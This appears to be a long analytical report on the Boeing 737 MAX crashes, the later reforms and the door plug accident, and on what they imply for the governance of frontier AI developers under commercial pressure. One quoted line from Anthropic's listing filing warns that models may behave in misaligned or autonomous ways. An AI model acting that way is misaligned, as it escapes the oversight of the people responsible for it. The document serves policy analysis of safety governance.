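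The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, which may explain why Boeing was in no hurry to repair it. But sending the notice it had already written would have taken almost no effort. Boeing even gave Lion Air a manual in August 2018 that explained how the alert worked. No one seems to have earned a bonus or met a deadline by withholding the notice, so a habit of keeping problems inside the company is a better explanation for why Boeing didn't send it.

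### Test hours and the warnings from the factory

In July 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the MAX's regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of support for flight tests and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. The motive was plainly to save money. It isn't clear that the reduced testing affected MCAS, because the problem Boeing missed was in what its tests simulated, and more hours of the same tests would probably not have found it.

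Leverkuhn's team also kept a clock in its conference room that counted down to the first flight and an earlier milestone. He called it an "excitement generator" but said it also reminded people of the schedule. Many well-run projects have something similar, so the clock is weak evidence of undue schedule pressure.

Pierson's complaint is more serious. On 9 June 2018 he e-mailed Campbell from the 737 factory in Renton to say that schedule pressure was harming quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said the military would stop work in such conditions. By his account, Campbell gave the reply about profit. Boeing continued to increase production and brought back retired employees.

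If Pierson's recollection is accurate, the manager's remark is the closest any manager in the MAX record comes to stating Stonecipher's view of the company. But the remark concerns how Boeing built the aircraft, and MCAS would have been just as dangerous in a perfectly built one, so the factory warnings are stronger evidence about Boeing's priorities in 2018 than about the cause of the crashes.

### What other investigators concluded

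The Indonesian investigators' final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned Boeing, including the assumption about pilots, the single sensor, the missing information in manuals and the disabled alert. Others concerned the miscalibrated sensor, the lack of proof that mechanics had tested it properly after fitting it, the incomplete log entry, and the crew's difficulty communicating and following checklists.

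Ethiopia's final report, from December 2022, put much more of the blame on MCAS. It attributed the sensor's false readings to electrical faults that it linked to production defects, which would make Pierson's warning directly relevant. The NTSB disagreed in its published comments, saying that the evidence indicated a foreign object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor, and that Ethiopia had paid too little attention to the crew's performance and the airline's training. Boeing had explained the cutout switches to airlines after the first crash, so it was reasonable to investigate how the airline had prepared its pilots. The NTSB still agreed that MCAS was part of the cause.

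The design was flawed however these two disagreements are resolved, because bird strikes and bad repairs are both foreseeable and an airliner has to survive the loss of one sensor.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel's report, focused more on how the FAA had missed the problem. It found that Boeing's documents would not have made FAA engineers aware of how MCAS worked, what data it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA had received information about MCAS only in fragments, through groups that didn't communicate with each other. According to the report, the agency would probably have demanded a special review of this use of the stabilizer if it had had a fuller picture, and might then have noticed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

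The FAA missed further chances after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 it estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. A February 2019 draft of the FAA's own review found that Boeing had complied with the certification rules. The House Transportation Committee took this as a sign that the rules were inadequate. The finding also means that much of what went wrong was legal, which is relevant to the criminal case.

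### The criminal case

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS's wider use. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Less than a tenth of that, $243.6 million, was a criminal penalty. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion and the victims' families $500 million.

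The agreement described the misconduct as "neither pervasive across the organization, nor undertaken by a large number of employees". It also stated that senior management had not facilitated it, and that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the expanded system. Taken at face value, these statements count against the view that a corrupt culture was to blame.

But prosecutors were describing a particular fraud, in wording they had negotiated with the company. Most of the failures to report problems described in the House report were outside that fraud. For example, the unit members who knew about the ten-second test broke no rule by not reporting it. So it may be that few people committed a crime but many more had learned not to pass on bad news.

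Prosecutors charged only one individual, Forkner, who had left Boeing for Southwest in 2018. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that the company was making him a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict makes it harder to blame the omission of MCAS on one dishonest pilot, though it doesn't establish that Boeing's admissions were false.

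That October, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the people killed were legally victims of Boeing's crime, because the crashes would not have happened without the deception. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off another MAX in flight, the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. In July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the deal in December, objecting to its terms for choosing an independent monitor.

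In May 2025 the Justice Department changed course and agreed not to prosecute Boeing in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, payments to victims' families and spending on safety and compliance. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case that November, writing that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the authority to refuse it. Some of the families asked a federal appeals court to revive the prosecution.

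### How much leads back to 1997

Every decision about MCAS can be explained without the merger. In 2011 Boeing was behind Airbus, had promised customers a cheap transition from older 737s, and had a large contract that penalized extra training. Any company in that position would be tempted to play down a new system, whatever its managers had believed in 1996. The sales promise also predated the merger. Boeing had made it easy for existing 737 pilots to switch to the generation it launched in 1993, and Southwest was the first customer for that generation, as it later was for the MAX.

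The pressures of 2011 to 2017 explain the training goal, the June 2013 plan and the cuts in testing well, but are a weaker explanation for the use of a single sensor. A second sensor input was technically possible, and Boeing added one after the crashes, but the record doesn't show that anyone rejected it in 2015 because of its price. A mistaken safety assessment is the better explanation. The company's divided responsibilities and the FAA's system of delegation failed to correct that mistake. Boeing received its delegated authority in 2009, twelve years after the merger.

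The House Transportation Committee connects the merger with the crashes. It relies on press accounts, economic research on share buybacks, and statements by current and former employees, who said that Boeing's emphasis had changed "slowly, but dramatically", whereas its account of MCAS cites dated documents from people who worked on the design. The employees' testimony is consistent with the view that managers' beliefs changed after 1997, but they didn't identify a decision about MCAS that would have been different without the merger.

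The merger could still have contributed earlier, through the outsourcing of the 787. It may also have made managers more willing to sign the Southwest clause, or to tell Pierson that Boeing had to make a profit. These links are plausible, but each depends on assumptions that can't be tested using the MAX documents.

Boeing's work on a military tanker makes a purely cultural explanation less convincing. Before the 737 MAX, but after the merger, the company developed a version of MCAS for the tanker, which was based on the 767. The international review panel noted important differences between the two versions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the tanker's version used more than one sensor and had less power to move the nose. The Air Force may have demanded more safeguards than an airline would, but Boeing's engineers evidently still knew how to build them.

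## What changed when Boeing reformed, 2019 to 2026

After the second MAX crash, Boeing changed its reporting lines within months but didn't rewrite its stated values until 2025. The reforms are therefore a rough test of Hopkins's argument that structure drives culture. If it does, people at Boeing should have begun to act differently soon after 2019, whereas old habits should have continued under the new reporting lines if culture can persist independently of structure.

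### New reporting lines, 2019 to 2022

In spring 2019, a temporary committee of Boeing's board began to review how the company designed aircraft. The board adopted the committee's recommendations later that year. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's report from February 2024, lists the main reforms up to 2022.

| Year | Change | Kind |
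|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A permanent board committee oversees aerospace safety | Structure |
| 2019 | All engineers report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive | Structure |
| 2019 | Employees can report concerns confidentially through an online portal, Speak Up | Structure |
| 2020 | The board can take back bonuses from executives over serious safety violations | Incentives |
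| 2020 | The FAA accepts the airliner division's safety management system | Structure |
| 2020–2021 | Senior managers promote three habits, "Seek, Speak & Listen" | Culture |
| 2021 | A chief aerospace safety officer reports to the chief engineer | Structure |
| 2021 | The office that runs the ODA separates from design engineers and business units | Structure |
| 2022 | An ombudsperson advises the ODA's unit members | Structure |

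Seven of the nine changes are structural, so the years up to 2023 are a better test of structural reform than the years that followed. Two of the structural changes directly addressed problems in the record of the MAX. Engineers who objected to a design now reported to managers who weren't responsible for delivering it on time. Unit members, the Boeing employees who certify work for the FAA, were supposed to have supervisors outside the business units whose aircraft they judged.

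A safety management system is a company-wide routine for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, acting on them and checking whether the action worked. Boeing was slow to adopt one. When the FAA asked manufacturers in 2009 about making such systems compulsory, Boeing replied that the benefits to its safety and compliance were "expected to be small", and that its main concern was to avoid disrupting the systems it already had. In its 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing promised to introduce a safety management system, which began operating in June 2021.

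### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug tore out of the left side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The plug, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, filled an exit opening that the airline didn't need. The cabin lost pressure at once, and a flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries. The pilots landed safely.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton. Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards, and all four were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug crept upwards by fractions of an inch over many flights until it came free. Even one bolt could have prevented the accident, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*.

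The trouble began with five damaged rivets beside the plug. On 1 September 2023 Boeing asked Spirit AeroSystems, which had built the fuselage, to repair them. Five days later a Spirit contractor, having confused the aircraft with another, recorded the rivets as replaced, but a Boeing inspector found that somebody had only painted over them. Spirit then declared the damage acceptable. Boeing disagreed, and its staff escalated the problem through three levels of management. On 17 September someone noted in Boeing's tracking system that anyone who removed the plug would first have to create a removal record, which lists the steps and inspections needed to reinstall a part properly.

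Until then, Boeing's staff had behaved much as a safety campaign would want, catching a false record, holding out for a proper repair and remembering the paperwork. But the next morning somebody opened the plug without creating the record, while the most experienced member of the door team, who usually did this job, was on leave. Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no door specialists were on duty, and left out the bolts. The following day an inspector signed off the rivet repair after checking the records, without looking at the aircraft. Investigators never learned who opened or closed the plug.

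### Why the reforms didn't prevent it

The NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The safety management system might have helped, but Boeing had not yet fully extended it to the 737 production line and aimed to do so by 2025. Investigators asked fifteen people from the line and its management about the system, and none could explain what it was. Most of them thought "safety culture" meant preventing injuries at work.

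The accident is therefore better evidence of how slowly the reforms reached the people building aircraft than of whether such a system works. Workers closed the plug almost three years after the FAA had accepted the system. Changing who engineers reported to could not have helped the door team much either.

Speak Up reached the factory, where employees used it to send 35 reports about the instructions for removing parts from January 2019 to April 2024. Boeing revised those instructions eleven times between 2013 and 2023, until they ran to more than 50 pages and listed more cases where a removal record was unnecessary than where one was needed. It also sent twelve alerts about them in four years. In June 2023 Boeing began a formal risk assessment, which it had not finished when the plug blew out.

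This looks much like BP's Texas City refinery, where workers learned to report hazards but the company hadn't provided the means to deal with them. Boeing's employees were willing to report problems, and the company responded mostly by adding text. This suggests that structure is a better explanation than culture, at least for the workers. It is less clear why managers kept choosing the same remedy.

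Inexperience was another cause. Before 2018 Boeing built about 52 of its 737s a month. Output fell below ten during the pandemic and recovered to between 30 and 38 before the accident. By then Boeing had lost many experienced workers and replaced them with people who often had never worked in manufacturing. An executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% a decade earlier to 25 or 30%. Four of the five door team members the NTSB interviewed had worked on 737 doors for less than two years. Boeing's head of quality knew of no company study of the risks this turnover created.

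The FAA had also missed the pattern. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton without mentioning the instructions for removing parts, even though these had come up in 16 compliance cases since 2018. The agency normally destroyed records of violations five years after closing a case, which made old problems harder to recognize. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommended keeping the records longer.

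Boeing's conduct after the accident also fitted badly with its written "just culture" policy, which promised to treat honest mistakes as something to learn from. At a briefing in June 2024, its head of quality told reporters that the crew who move aircraft had closed the door plug. The NTSB had not authorized the briefing and stopped sharing investigative information with Boeing. At a hearing that August, the head of quality agreed that the interviews had not identified who closed the plug. One leader on the door team told investigators he felt at risk of reprisal while the company looked for the people involved.

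### What the expert panel found

Congress had ordered a separate review of Boeing in 2020, after the MAX crashes. A panel that included NASA specialists in safety culture and human factors carried it out from March 2023 to February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. It held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA employees ranging from line workers to senior executives. Its report contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

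The panel concluded that the 2021 reorganization had reduced the opportunities to interfere with ODA unit members or retaliate against them. But Boeing could still punish a unit member through salary or through the rankings that affect who is furloughed first. Some unit members told the panel that after concerns about interference came up, their leaders had begun to treat them differently or had given them new assignments they hadn't asked for. A company supervisor who controlled a unit member's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of that person's work for the FAA.

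At least a year after the reorganization, some engineers in the ODA still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with their new ones, despite the change "on paper". The written procedures that the panel reviewed still described the old structure, and none explained how work was supposed to get done under the new one.

The panel's evidence fits two readings. The cultural reading is that old habits overrode the new reporting structure, and the best evidence for it is that engineers kept reporting to their old managers even though Boeing had formally given them new ones. Hopkins could argue instead that Boeing had never really moved the authority. Engineers have good reasons to keep going to an old manager if he still influences their pay and the procedures still name him. The pay finding supports this second reading because it shows that the old managers still had that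 influence.

The panel found similar confusion about how to report a safety concern. Employees didn't know which of several systems to use, doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Managers didn't consistently enter these concerns into the safety management system, so nobody could be sure that the company had dealt with them. A manager who set an employee's pay might also have to investigate that employee's report. The panel recommended more independent investigations and a way to record concerns raised informally.

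Attitudes seem to have changed less than procedures. Boeing employees told the panel that the safety management system was not supposed to disrupt existing safety programmes, much as the company had told the FAA fourteen years earlier. Employees in every kind of job doubted the new system would last. The panel also thought Boeing had paid attention to "Speak" but little or none to "Seek" or "Listen", a view based partly on how few questions Boeing staff asked the visiting experts.

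When Boeing developed the 757 and 767, its specialists in human factors, who study how pilots use an aircraft and make mistakes in it, worked together in the Seattle area. The panel described their cockpit work as the gold standard, but found that reorganization, decentralization, downsizing and the relocation of the headquarters had later eroded their influence. The mistaken assumption that pilots would deal with MCAS in about four seconds was a human factors failure, though the panel doesn't link it to this loss of influence. The loss began with managers' decisions and didn't require the specialists to change their beliefs. Boeing told the panel that it was rebuilding the group.

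The panel also heard that FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's own oversight staff and Boeing's unit members without consulting them. The House committee had made a similar complaint in 2020. FAA managers could therefore overrule a unit member even if that person had complete protection inside Boeing.

These findings are limited because the panel relied mainly on interviews and gave few figures. A complaint from "some" unit members could have come from five people or fifty in a unit of more than 1,000. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees before their interviews, and some panel members thought the employees treated the interviews as an audit, which would tend to make them cautious. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of whether the ODA reforms were working, but the company didn't provide any.

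### How much safety counted towards pay

Boeing's board had also begun to link executive pay to safety. In 2022, operational performance made up 15 percentage points of the company score that determined annual bonuses, including 5 for product safety. Executives received 116% of their target based on Boeing's results, and the panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of the final award. Executives also had to complete training in the safety management system to qualify for long-term awards.

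Only about $40,000 of a $1 million executive bonus would therefore have depended on product safety, so the period up to 2023 is a weak test of safety incentives.

After the door plug accident, Boeing gave safety and quality more weight in its bonuses. If incentives matter most, performance should have improved soon afterwards. There are signs that it did, but by then the FAA had also removed much of the reward for building aircraft faster.

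### The production cap, Ortberg and Spirit

In January 2024 the FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s for inspection and stopped Boeing from increasing production of the MAX. According to the news site Infobae, the agency capped output at 38 a month until October 2025. It also put more inspectors in the factories, and senior FAA officials met Boeing weekly to review its progress. Managers could still rush an aircraft to meet a delivery date, but Boeing couldn't raise its production rate by doing so.

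In June 2024 Boeing also revised its instructions for removing parts. It changed its records system so that only employees who had taken extra training could start a removal. It also began to document on-the-job training, which the door team had previously received by working alongside somebody experienced. These changes are more modest than a new reporting line, but they address the cause of the accident more directly.

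Kelly Ortberg became chief executive in August 2024. His main cultural reform was a new set of "Values and Behaviors". Boeing says employees wrote them through surveys, focus groups and a 40-person team from across the company. This reverses the approach of 1998, when Condit and Stonecipher chose the team slogan and presented it to senior managers. OPB (2025) reported that by June 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had credited Ortberg with many safety improvements but said more needed doing.

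In 2025 Boeing completed its repurchase of Spirit AeroSystems, twenty years after selling the Wichita plant. Common ownership might make disputes like the one over the rivets easier to resolve. In that case, the two companies disagreed for more than two weeks about five rivets, and Spirit's employees in Renton couldn't see the system Boeing used to track the problem. Both sides now work for the same owner, so they no longer need to defend separate companies' interests. But the purchase doesn't by itself improve the fuselages, because Boeing also took on the Wichita plant's people, tools and schedule pressure.

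### A fine for pressure on a unit member

The clearest sign that old conduct survived the new ODA is the $3.1 million fine that the FAA proposed in September 2025. Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reported a year later that Boeing had paid it earlier in 2026. According to Infobae, the FAA found hundreds of violations of quality procedures at Renton and Wichita between September 2023 and February 2024, and said that Boeing had sought certification for two aircraft that weren't fit to receive it.

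The FAA also found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already decided that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. This happened at least a year and a half after the reorganization meant to protect unit members, and during or just before the expert panel's last months of work.

The case shows that somebody still thought such pressure worth trying, even with an ombudsperson in place and an outside panel questioning the company's employees, but one case can't show how common it was. The unit member's judgment is some evidence that the reforms helped, but unit members at Boeing had also recognized undue pressure in the 2016 survey, before any of these reforms.

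The FAA said the fine was the largest the law allowed. It was roughly a fifth to a quarter of what Moody's had once estimated Boeing earned on a single MAX. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of the Alaska Airlines accident, said Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. On the incentives view, he is probably right that Boeing could absorb them, but the threat of losing permission to build more aircraft was a far larger penalty.

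### How Boeing got its authority back

An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for three years, and that September it let Boeing issue some certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

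This arrangement was the closest the reforms came to a controlled experiment. The same factories produced the aircraft in both sets of weeks, so if Boeing's unit members had been more lenient than the government's inspectors, they should have reported fewer faults. After eight months, FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" from the two groups. The FAA returned the authority to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

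The result is good evidence that unit members could judge finished aircraft about as strictly as the FAA. But everyone involved knew about the comparison, and nobody at Boeing would have wanted to lose the authority again by approving a bad aircraft. The FAA published its conclusion without the underlying counts. The experiment also tested the last check on a finished aircraft, whereas the failures behind MCAS came years earlier, when engineers were designing the system.

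### Company surveys and former managers

Boeing surveyed its staff around the start of 2025 and again that November. Boeing reported that 79% of employees in the second survey were proud to work there, up from 67% in the first. The figure usually quoted for 2013 is 91%. Answers improved on every question that appeared in both surveys, and more employees planned to stay for at least a year. But employees wanted leaders to spend more time on the factory floor and in the office, listen to their teams and act on what they heard. They also thought teams could support one another better.

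The 12-point rise in pride over nine months is large, and its timing fits Ortberg's programme, but pride doesn't measure safety. In 2013, when 91% of employees were reportedly proud of the company, a group of them planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system so that it would attract less attention. The rise may also reflect Boeing's recovery in 2025 from an especially bad year, since surveys by Grunberg and his colleagues had shown that morale at Boeing followed the company's fortunes.

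Boeing's summary of the survey also doesn't give a response rate, so the least satisfied employees may not have answered. Some of the people who doubted that Speak Up was anonymous may have doubted that the survey was, too. More useful measures would be how many employees had reported a safety problem in the past year, what had happened as a result and whether they would report one again. The NTSB similarly said in June 2025 that Boeing needed accurate, continuing data about its safety culture (*Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025), and it asked the FAA to appoint an independent panel to examine that culture.

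Two former managers gave much more critical accounts in 2026, after appearing in or responding to *Freefall*, a Netflix documentary about Boeing. Merle Meyers, who left in 2023, told the financial news site Zonebourse that he still heard from people about growing pressure on production, quality and engineering teams. He was especially worried that rejected parts were getting mixed up with good ones. Ed Pierson, who had warned the 737's general manager about the Renton factory in 2018, said that Boeing had not solved the problems in the film and that its measures were inadequate.

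Meyers said the old Boeing avoided costs by adopting employees' ideas, which could save money and improve safety together, while the newer Boeing simply cut costs. His account of the old Boeing fits the company's history before the merger quite well. In the late 1980s, for example, Boeing planned a sheet-metal plant with its unions.

Both men know the factories, and Pierson's earlier warning deserves weight because he gave it before the first crash. But neither works there now, so Meyers depends on what others tell him, and unhappy employees are more likely than happy ones to contact a known critic. Pierson runs a foundation that campaigns on aviation safety. Boeing replied that some of the allegations made over the years were unfounded, and that it had dealt with others or was still working on them.

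The survey results and the critics' claims can both be true. Four in five employees may be proud of Boeing while a production team somewhere is under pressure to accept a bad part, and that pressure can be enough to cause an accident.

### Too many changes at once

From 2019 to 2023 Boeing changed its structure much more than its pay or its stated values, and the results were disappointing. This is evidence against the strongest version of the structural view, that behaviour changes almost as soon as authority does. But even these years are an imperfect test, because Boeing lost many experienced workers as a result of the pandemic and the grounding of the MAX. A reform that would have improved conduct in a stable workforce might have had no visible effect.

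Any improvement in Boeing's conduct after January 2024 could have had several causes, which are almost impossible to separate. The FAA capped production and sent more inspectors, Boeing changed its bonuses and its chief executive, prosecutors reopened the criminal case, and reporters covered faults that they might once have ignored. Boeing had also suspended share buybacks in 2019, so managers no longer had to find cash for them every quarter.

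The FAA's extra attention also distorts the measurements. More inspectors will find more violations even if a factory is getting better. Employees who expect an inspector may follow instructions more carefully, which makes the factory look better than it will be after the inspector leaves. Some of the improvement after 2024 may be due to FAA oversight and disappear if the agency relaxes that oversight.

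### Boeing in late 2026

Since the FAA returned Boeing's authority, the company's situation has become a little more like it was before the crashes. Zonebourse reported that Boeing was raising MAX production to 47 aircraft a month and aimed to deliver about 500 during the year. In August the FAA ordered inspections of about 471 MAX aircraft after cracks were found in a structural reinforcement near the forward service door, but it let the planes keep flying.

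*FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 2 November that missing records of production checks had raised concerns about fuel tanks igniting in a lightning strike. Paperwork was also missing in the door plug case. But Boeing was building 787s long before the reforms, so missing records for an old aircraft would be weak evidence of the company's present condition.

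A week later Boeing's commercial division said it would cut 5% of its workforce because output was rising more slowly than planned. Earlier layoffs had damaged employees' trust in the company. If these cuts reach unit members, Boeing will also have to show that it didn't select anyone for layoff because they had made an unwelcome decision about an aircraft.

The next day Don Ruhmann, Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, told a conference in Montreal that executives who relied only on dashboards and reports could lose touch with the work. He said that difficult information usually surfaces first on the factory floor, and that employees would keep providing it if they felt heard, respected and protected (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026). In 2001 Condit had moved the headquarters partly to keep executives out of day-to-day operations.

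Later that month Boeing cleared a regulatory hurdle for the North Line, a new 737 assembly line, but it still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from it and speed up production (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

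## What the case implies for frontier AI developers under commercial pressure

Since 2020, several writers on AI have used the 737 MAX as a warning for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like Boeing, these companies sell complicated products that outsiders find hard to check, and they compete at least as hard as Boeing and Airbus did in 2011. One of them, Anthropic, went public in November 2026, so it now also has public shareholders to satisfy.

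### Who has made the comparison

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield used the crashes to argue against industry self-regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They blamed the FAA for delegating so much oversight to Boeing. The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) focused more on motives, arguing that AI executives have personal legacies as well as profits at stake, which could tempt them to put speed ahead of safety.

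*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws six lessons from accidents such as Chernobyl and uses Boeing to illustrate the one about incentives. It identifies the same problem in AI companies that reward staff for releases and growth but give safety reviewers no veto. The paper is concerned with AI systems already in use and rejects the focus on apocalyptic risks from future ones.

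*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is about the frontier developers themselves. The normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule because nothing has gone wrong yet, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Barkett and colleagues think production pressure, past success, poor internal communication and weakening outside oversight all push organizations to accept such departures, and they see all four in AI development. Their closest parallel with Boeing is that AI developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

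### Where their account of Boeing is too simple

Some of the errors are small. The Center for AI Policy calls MCAS an autopilot flaw, although MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand. It also says that Boeing had pleaded guilty, but Boeing had only agreed to plead guilty, and a judge later rejected the agreement.

Barkett and colleagues make a more important error about why nobody fixed MCAS. They write that "Boeing's engineers knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode their concerns. That fairly describes how managers rejected the airspeed check. But when employees asked about MCAS, their coworkers reassured them, and the record doesn't show a manager overruling anyone.

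A safety team with a veto is useful when managers overrule people who understand a danger. It would probably have done little about MCAS, because nobody with the power to stop the design seems to have put the facts together. Boeing needed instead to repeat its safety analysis after changing the design, and to send unanswered questions to somebody outside the project.

Normalization of deviance doesn't fit MCAS very well either. NASA's engineers saw damaged seals on flight after flight and got used to them. Boeing made MCAS more powerful a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, so the company had no run of successful passenger flights to reassure it. The idea better fits the Renton factory, where Boeing kept issuing alerts about the same instructions and delivering aircraft until a door plug blew out.

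Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety activities. That pressure explains the campaign against simulator training, but nobody has shown that Boeing chose a single sensor to save money. Kroll and colleagues use Silicon Valley Bank and Facebook as examples of suppressing bad news, but Boeing would have been a good example too, because its delegates apparently never told the FAA about the ten-second test.

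The arguments in the two 2026 papers don't depend on the McDonnell Douglas merger, so doubts about the merger's importance don't weaken the comparison with AI.

### Five features compared

| Feature | Boeing when it developed the MAX | Frontier AI developers | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | Program leaders and the FAA | Executives, with a board above them | No US agency certifies a model before release |
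| Whom safety staff answer to | Managers responsible for cost and delivery | Executives who also want to release models | Some of these executives founded their companies partly out of concern about safety |
| What people gain from growth | Large stock awards for executives, mostly salary for engineers | Large shareholdings for founders and many employees | Safety staff may gain from a higher share price too |
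| Who does the evaluations | Boeing's engineers and FAA delegates on its payroll | The developer's staff and some invited outsiders | No regulator delegated the work or set the pass mark |
| How dissent reaches the board | Through managers | Internal channels, resignations and public statements | Unhappy staff can move to a competitor |

### Who can stop a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or someone he chose made the final decision on releases, with advice from an internal group of safety experts, and the board could reverse it. When OpenAI restructured that October, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that a safety committee at its controlling nonprofit could halt a release. Boeing's board had no permanent safety committee until after both crashes. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these details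 may have changed.

Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, left such decisions to internal councils in its February 2025 framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company at 10% for its leaders' stated commitment to managing risk, compared with 50% for Anthropic. These scores measure what companies have written down, which can differ a good deal from what they do, as with Boeing's written "just culture" policy.

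Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, and Anthropic says it designed the trust to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. But according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust can fill the fourth of those seats only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

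The seven founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's listing documents that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He thinks that it looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

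It isn't clear that Anthropic's trust could stop the founders from releasing a model. In October 2024 the company put Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in charge of its safety policy. He therefore had a stake in both caution and progress, much as Michael Teal did in his two jobs on the MAX.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had listed in June. Alphabet, then called Google, went public in 2004. OpenAI was still seeking private funding in late September, Reuters reported.

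Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. Most other holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year, The Tech Portal reports. So until about mid-May 2027, many employees will have much of their wealth in shares they can't sell, and delaying a model could lower the value of those shares. At Boeing, executives had the strongest incentives of this kind. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the selfish motive, but a higher share price still benefits a founder who wants to fund good causes.

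Anthropic's spending commitments may create more pressure than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal puts them at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The company's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. About $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It can afford a delay of some months, but it must grow a great deal to pay for the rest.

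Boeing created a similar problem by signing its contract with Southwest before its engineers had settled how MCAS would work. Anthropic, too, has made promises before knowing what its safety tests will find, and those promises make delay more expensive. The comparison is loose because Boeing's contract penalized a specific safety measure, while a computing contract costs the same whether or not Anthropic releases a model.

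A listing also forces a company to disclose more. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic's filing has about 94 pages of risk factors. It warns that the company's models may behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and that the damage from a catastrophe could be too large to insure.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in a message that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow development unless the rest of the industry did too. Both could be true if Amodei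 meant delaying a particular unsafe model, but employees and investors could easily disagree later about what he had promised.

### Evaluators and dissenters

Most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Developers that give evaluators more access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence what the evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish. The paper describes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and the top two aren't yet feasible.

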